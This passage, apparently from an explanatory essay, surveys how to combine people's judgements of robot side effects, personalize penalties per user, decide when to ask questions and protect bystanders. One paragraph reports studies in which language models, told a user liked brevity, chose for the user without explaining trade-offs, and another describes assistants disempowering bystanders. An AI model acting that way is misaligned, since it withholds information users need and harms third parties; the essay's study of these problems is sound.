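This rules out a perfect rule for combining rankings, but designers can still have good reasons to prefer one rule to another. Conitzer and colleagues say that the usual response is to relax the second condition. The Borda count does this, which is why adding the long detour changed the order of the other two routes. The theorem also assumes that nobody can compare one person's preferences with another's, and *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) points out that this assumption may not hold for AI systems. Taking the mean penalty avoids Arrow's result by making such comparisons, but it assumes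 that a 10 from one person is as severe as a 10 from another.

The second theorem, by Amartya Sen, concerns private matters. Suppose a robot has time to tidy Ana's desk, Ben's desk or neither. Ana would most like it to tidy neither, then her own, then Ben's. Ben would most like it to tidy Ana's, then his own, then neither. If each of them decides about their own desk, the robot leaves Ana's alone and tidies Ben's. But both would have preferred it to tidy Ana's instead. Sen proved that no rule can always give at least two people control over their own affairs and also respect every unanimous preference.

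Mishra infers that no democratic method can respect all users' private preferences at once, and recommends building systems for narrower groups. This goes further than the theorem, which shows only that some combinations of preferences create a conflict. The conflict over the desks disappears if the robot ignores what Ana and Ben think about each other's desks. That restriction seems reasonable for many household side effects.

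A sensible rule for combining judgements can fail when a model has to generalize. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that if software scores options by a weighted sum of fixed features, standard training can rank option A below option B even when every rater prefers A. The same few weights must also fit all the other comparisons, which can outweigh the unanimous one. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) studies how to enforce guarantees against such failures when the software can measure how similar the options are.

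Designers can at least disclose which rule they chose. Mishra suggests publishing the voting rule in a model's documentation. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to serve people with different values, recommends that researchers report who sets any safety limits and whether those limits suppress some groups' views more than others'.

Designers can also try several rules on the same labels before choosing one. If 60% of people put the vase at 10, the robot would go around it under the mean, the median or the maximum, so designers would not need to agree on which rule is fairest. At 20% or 40%, the rules give different results, and those are the cases to discuss with the people who will live with the robot.

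## When should the penalty be fitted to each user?

Suppose the 100 people who disagree about the vase each live alone, with their own vase and robot. They no longer need a common penalty, because each robot can learn from its owner. Forty owners would lose 10 points if their robots drove through, so those robots take the detour, which loses 3 points. The other 60 robots drive through, and their owners lose nothing. The average loss is 1.2 points per home, compared with 3 if every robot takes the detour and 4 if none does.

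Learning a separate penalty for each user or group is called personalization. It saves most when opinion is split near the point where a single rule would switch routes:

| Owners who object | Average cost of the best single rule | Average cost if each home has its own penalty | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 (drive through) | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2 (drive through) | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 30% | 3 (either route) | 0.9 | 2.1 |
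| 40% | 3 (detour) | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 3 (detour) | 2.7 | 0.3 |

Robots will misjudge some owners. If each robot has a chance e of doing so, the average cost in the 40% case is 1.2 + 4.6e. That stays below 3 as long as e is less than 39%, so even rough personalization can be worthwhile.

These savings depend on three conditions. The person who answers must be the one who bears the harm, the preference must last until the robot acts on it, and the savings must outweigh the burden of learning the preference.

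### When a question pays for itself

A robot that takes the detour by default gains 3 points per trip if it learns that its owner doesn't care about the vase, and nothing if the owner does. If 40% of owners care, asking gains an average of 1.8 points per trip. If interrupting the owner to ask loses 5 points, the average total gain exceeds that loss on the third trip.

*Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule for web agents that shop and book travel for one person over many months. A question is worth asking if the expected number of later uses of the answer exceeds the cost of asking divided by the gain per use. In the paper's example, learning which seat a traveller prefers has a cost of 0.15 and a gain of 0.05 per booking, so the question is worth asking if the agent expects more than three bookings, but an agent that considers only the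 current booking will never ask it.

In tests with simulated users, 34.4% of the preferences worth learning over 20 tasks were of this kind. An agent that judged each question by its value for the current task learned 5.1% of them, while one that considered later tasks learned 80.3%. But an agent that asked about everything it didn't know did worse than one that never asked.

Current agents seem to ask too little, or about the wrong things. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, completed 91.6% of the required actions but only 69.4% of the decisions that depended on the user. When the option a user had preferred in the past was unavailable, agents asked 2.3 times as many questions and did better on facts they could learn only by asking. They may assume that a user's old choice still holds until something forces them to check.

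### How a robot adapts to a new user

No user will answer questions about every object in the house, so most methods reuse what earlier users taught the robot. One approach combines a shared model with a few answers from the new user. *LoRe* (2025) and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) both learn a small set of scores from many people and then give each user a personal weight for each score. With household labels, the result might look like this:

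penalty for one user = w₁ × breakage + w₂ × mess + w₃ × noise

(The scores that software learns may not have such clear names.) The robot then has to learn only three weights for a new user. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) estimates such weights from comparisons, choosing each pair based on the remaining uncertainty about the user.

A few answers can mislead, so the software needs a reason not to overreact to them. In the method of Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, each user's weights are the population's weights plus a personal deviation, and training discourages large deviations. A simple average has a similar effect:

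personal penalty = (k × shared penalty + sum of the user's labels) / (k + number of labels)

Suppose the shared penalty for breaking a vase is 4 and k is also 4. After one "none" label from the new user, the penalty is 16/5, or 3.2, and the robot still takes the detour. After two, it is 16/6, or about 2.7, and the robot drives through. A larger k would require more such labels before the robot departed from the shared view.

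A second approach is to find earlier users who resemble the new one. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026), a study of software that adapts its screens to people's tastes, treats a new user as a mixture of earlier users and updates the mixture after every answer. Suppose 40% of earlier users treasured their ornaments, the rest didn't, and each type gives its typical answer 90% of the time. If a new user calls a broken figurine "severe", the chance that they treasure ornaments rises from 40% to 86%. The expected penalty for the vase is then 8.6, and the robot goes around the vase without asking about it. If the user says "none", the chance falls to 7% and the robot drives through.

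Sorting users into types is a convenient simplification, but people don't always fit the types. *P-GenRM* (2026), which predicts individual users' preferences between chatbot answers, gained about two percentage points in accuracy from sorting users into 50 types, and slightly less with 100 or 125. In *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025), 12 people taught a robot how features of the situation, such as the sharpness of the utensil it was carrying, should change its distance from a person. Six wanted roughly the same behavior, and the other six described five different variations.

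The types can also be left for the software to discover. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, assume that a hidden variable, z, explains why people choose differently. Their method has four steps:

1. An encoder reads several choices by one person and turns them into a probability distribution over z, which is a short list of numbers.
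2. A reward model takes a situation and a value of z, and predicts how much that person would like the situation.
3. Training adjusts both models until they predict people's choices well, while keeping the distribution of z close to a standard one.
4. The agent practises with many values of z. When it meets a new user, it infers z from a few answers and acts on it without further training.

The encoder also outputs an uncertainty estimate, so the agent can ask the questions that would narrow down z the most. In simulated robot tasks, an agent that chose its questions this way needed half as many answers to perform as well as one that asked random questions. An ordinary model, trained on simulated people who wanted a robot to go to different places, averaged their preferences and sent the robot somewhere none of them wanted.

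Poddar and colleagues also tested the method on chatbot answers, using between two and eight choices per user. With two invented types of user, one valuing helpfulness and the other honesty, accuracy rose from 50% for an ordinary model to 75%. With four types it rose only from 53% to 61%. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all the users agreed, so these figures overstate the benefit for a population that agrees about most things.

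### How many answers each user has to give

Estimates of how many answers each user must give range from three to about a hundred, partly because the software has to learn much more in some studies than in others. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee past a laptop and a person. People who demonstrate such a task tend to neglect some feature of it, such as the distance to the person. The robot works out which feature they neglected, discards what it had inferred about that feature, and asks the user to choose between movements that differ in it. In simulations, this improved the outcome over standard questioning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten.

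Merker and colleagues then had 12 people answer ten questions per task. The targeted questions helped significantly, and so did telling people which feature to watch. But the researchers gave participants the four goals, so the study measured how fast a robot can learn a known standard rather than a personal one. One participant wasn't sure how much weight to give the highlighted feature compared with the others, and another preferred to balance the features without such guidance. A penalty needs that balance because the robot has to weigh the laptop against the delay.

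More complicated preferences take longer to learn. In the study of sharp utensils, the benefit levelled off somewhere between 50 and 100 questions.

The best evidence on household robots comes from *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026), which used an extended version of the living-room ratings collected by Tjomsland and colleagues. In this version, 444 people each judged about 21 scenes. Predictions based on the scene alone had a correlation of about 0.3 with people's actual ratings. The correlation rose to between 0.53 and 0.57 when the software also learned something about each rater, and each person's first few ratings helped most.

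Some of this gain may come from learning how strict each rater is, because the model includes a term for that. A strict rater may mind side effects more, in which case the penalty should be higher, or may just prefer low numbers. Ozbey and colleagues also tested the model on further ratings from the people it was trained on, so the result doesn't show how well it would work for someone new.

The number of answers is also a poor measure of effort. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis how fast an assistive robot should move, how often it should notify them and how close it should come. Comparing every pair of settings would have taken 153 answers. Participants managed about 41 in the 30 minutes allowed, so the full set would have taken nearly two hours. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds. Saying what they liked and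 disliked took 6 minutes 16 seconds, but participants found it less mentally and physically demanding than the questionnaire. A language model then turned their comments into rules for the robot.

Research on chatbots gives conflicting results about how many of a user's earlier choices are needed to predict their later ones. *P-GenRM* predicted users' choices with 59.8% accuracy from one earlier choice, 64.6% from two, 72.7% from three and 72.5% from four. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* needed a few dozen choices.

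Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from fitting weights to each user in two large collections of real preferences, one with a median of 225 comparisons per user. Switching off the personal part of the model hardly changed its accuracy. For new users, adapting to five answers made predictions 1.2 percentage points worse than using the shared weights, and adapting to 50 answers made them no better. The same method worked well when the researchers added artificial differences between users, so it can find personal preferences of that kind, but it might miss weaker or more complicated ones.

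They also found a bug in the code released with *LoRe*. The code formatted rejected answers differently from preferred ones, so the model could tell them apart by stray brackets and quotation marks. With the bug fixed, the model's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than that of the model it started from.

Fitting the penalty to each user may be easier for a robot than for a chatbot, because a robot passes the same vase every day and can ask about it directly, while a chatbot may get questions with as little in common as poetry and tax. Still, the failure with five answers shows the risk of inferring someone's whole character from a few labels. Designers can check for this problem by comparing the personal penalty with the shared one on labels the robot has not yet seen.

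### The first days with a new user

The robot needs a default penalty for new users who haven't answered any questions yet. The shared penalty is the obvious choice, and results from Eldagla and colleagues support it. For people outside the training data, their shared model was 2.9 percentage points more accurate than the general model they started from.

A shared penalty that works well on average is not safe enough when the damage is irreversible. If 20% of owners object to losing a vase, a robot that follows the shared penalty will break it on the first day, and those owners can't get it back. Asking first would save an average of 1.4 points per home, minus the burden of answering. The safest default for irreversible damage is therefore the one Zhang and colleagues use, in which the robot changes only what the user has explicitly permitted. The shared penalty is usually good enough for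 reversible damage such as a dirty rug, because the user can complain and have the rug cleaned.

A cautious default may go uncorrected when it doesn't suit the user. An owner whose vase breaks will tell the robot, but an owner who doesn't care about the vase may never learn that the robot is taking a longer route, and could lose 3 points per trip for years. A robot that starts cautiously should therefore tell the user what it is avoiding and offer to stop avoiding it.

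Letting users volunteer information also helps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *It’s like a pet... but my pet doesn’t collect data about me*, invited 15 American households to design a shared robot. Some participants were willing to spend a month or two training it. Others wanted to do little more than point out the objects it should avoid, which would be enough to protect the vase.

### People who never answered a question

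A user can forgive damage to their own vase but not to a neighbour's. Suppose that in 20 of the 60 homes where the user doesn't care, the vase belongs to somebody else, who would lose 10 points if it broke. Personalization now loses 40 × 3 points to detours and 20 × 10 to broken vases, an average of 3.2 per home. That is worse than the 3 per home lost by sending every robot around the vase, even though every user answered truthfully.

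An agent can also harm other people without damaging anything. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager, leaving the rest of the team nowhere to meet. They measured this kind of harm in simulated grids where a user and a bystander each try to reach goals while an assistant moves boxes out of the user's way. They counted the bystander as harmed if the bystander's actions had less influence on what happened next than they would with an assistant that acts at random. This happened in 27% to 96% of the grids, depending on the set-up.

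The researchers designed the grids to reveal the problem, so these percentages don't estimate how often real assistants harm bystanders. The assistant was also trying to increase the user's control over the grid rather than follow learned preferences. In the same layout, the rate of harm varied a great deal with the assistant's objective, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Harm therefore depends on the objective the designer chooses as well as on how crowded the surroundings are.

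The households in the study by Li and colleagues thought about other people without much prompting. The 36 participants, aged 3 to 67, met a robot that a researcher controlled remotely, and discussed using it at home. The study was about privacy, but many of the same conflicts would arise over side effects such as breakage. Most participants wanted a separate profile for each person, so that the robot could announce itself to one and stay silent for another. About half the households wanted to limit what guests could do with it, and several suggested a "guest mode". Participants also worried about what it might record of visitors and even of a mail carrier.

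Separate profiles work while people are apart. One participant pointed out that recognizing you is no use unless the robot can also recognize the person next to you. Some households could not agree on which rooms the robot should enter. In one, a mother suggested sending it to check on her children in their rooms, and her 11-year-old daughter replied that she would tell it to turn off. The mother could imagine the two of them going back and forth. Such a household would still need a rule for combining its members' judgements about a vase in a shared hallway, however good the robot's profiles were.

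The participants were mostly White and well educated, and they met the robot once in a laboratory, so the study shows what kinds of conflict to expect but not how common they are.

### Profiles that outlast a mood

A user who is late for a train may tell a robot to hurry and not worry about the vase. If the software stores that as a lasting preference, the robot may break the vase on a day when the user is in no hurry. People's answers also change from week to week for no clear reason, so a profile built in one session may include answers the user would no longer give.

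The designer can give a user's answers less weight as they age. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) recommends learning from what a user has approved and denied, and letting those preferences fade, instead of offering a permanent "always allow" button. In the earlier example with a shared penalty of 4, two "none" labels brought the vase's penalty down to 2.7. If a label loses half its weight every month, the penalty rises to 3.2 after a month and the robot returns to the detour, which is a good moment to ask again. Users might tire of repeated questions about minor damage, such as damage to a doormat, so the designer could let those answers fade more slowly. The participants in the household study expected their preferences to change as they got used to the robot, and wanted settings they could revise.

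An agent can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) calls this over-personalization and gives the example of a hotel recommendation that mentions the user's interest in cosmetic surgery. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) found a more serious case. It tested language models on 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. When the stored notes about the user were neutral, the models almost always explained the trade-off. When the notes recorded that the user liked short answers, one Gemini model chose for the user without explaining the trade-off in 38% of its answers, DeepSeek in 33%, and three other models in 15%, 10% and 3%. A preference for short answers could similarly lead a coding agent to leave out the warning that a clean-up will delete the only copy of a file.

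Personalization also requires the agent to store information that some users would rather keep private, such as a list of the objects they treasure, which could help a burglar. Wang and colleagues' agent weighs the risk of disclosure against the usefulness of an answer, so it asks about a sensitive subject only if the answer would be especially useful. In a shared home, a robot has to know who is in the room to apply the right profile, and participants in the household study suggested recognizing people by face, voice or fingerprint. Protecting one person's settings from another could therefore mean collecting more data about both. Most participants wanted the data to stay in the home, or at least out of the manufacturer's reach.

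### A common minimum with personal settings above it

One compromise is to set a minimum penalty for harming others, which no user can lower, and to let users choose all other penalties. For each side effect, the robot would use the larger of the common minimum and the user's own penalty. A user could set the penalty for damaging their own vase to 0, but not the penalty for scratching a neighbour's door. They could still raise the door penalty if they wanted the robot to be more careful.

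In the 100 homes, with the minimum, the robot would go around the 20 vases that belong to somebody else and the 40 whose owners care. The average loss would be 60 × 3 / 100, or 1.8, compared with 3.2 for purely personal penalties and 3 for a detour everywhere. If the robot can't tell whose vase it is, the minimum has to cover every vase and the average loss rises to 3.

Fixed limits may also be justified to protect users themselves. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes what people say they want, what their behaviour suggests they want and what would best serve their deeper values. It argues that if the third differs from the first two, developers should add constraints that don't come from the user's input. Such constraints are harder to justify than those that protect a neighbour, because the developer would be overruling users about their own affairs. Asking users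 to confirm before the agent does irreversible damage would protect their deeper interests while leaving the decision to them.

The main objection to a common minimum is that someone still has to decide which effects it covers. A robot that vacuums at ten at night disturbs the people downstairs, and one that tidies a shared kitchen moves other people's things. If the minimum covers every effect on anyone else, little is left for personal settings in a block of flats or an open-plan office. If it covers only serious damage, neighbours have to put up with the noise. Families also disagree about who counts as "others", so the minimum might or might not cover effects on a teenager's bedroom. In the study by Li and colleagues, six of the eight households with children discussed parental controls, and parents expected those controls to change as the children grew up.

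The objection is correct, but it applies equally to a robot with no common minimum. Omitting the minimum is also a choice about where to draw the line, and it leaves neighbours unprotected unless the user happens to care about them. A minimum at least makes the choice visible, so people can challenge it. It also means fewer disputes need a collective decision, since nobody has to vote on a vase that matters only to its owner.

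The people who would bear the harm should have a say in how much harm is acceptable, and they are often not the ones giving the robot feedback. For noise at night, a designer would need to ask the people downstairs. A landlord or an employer could also set a stricter minimum for one building, as many already do with quiet hours.
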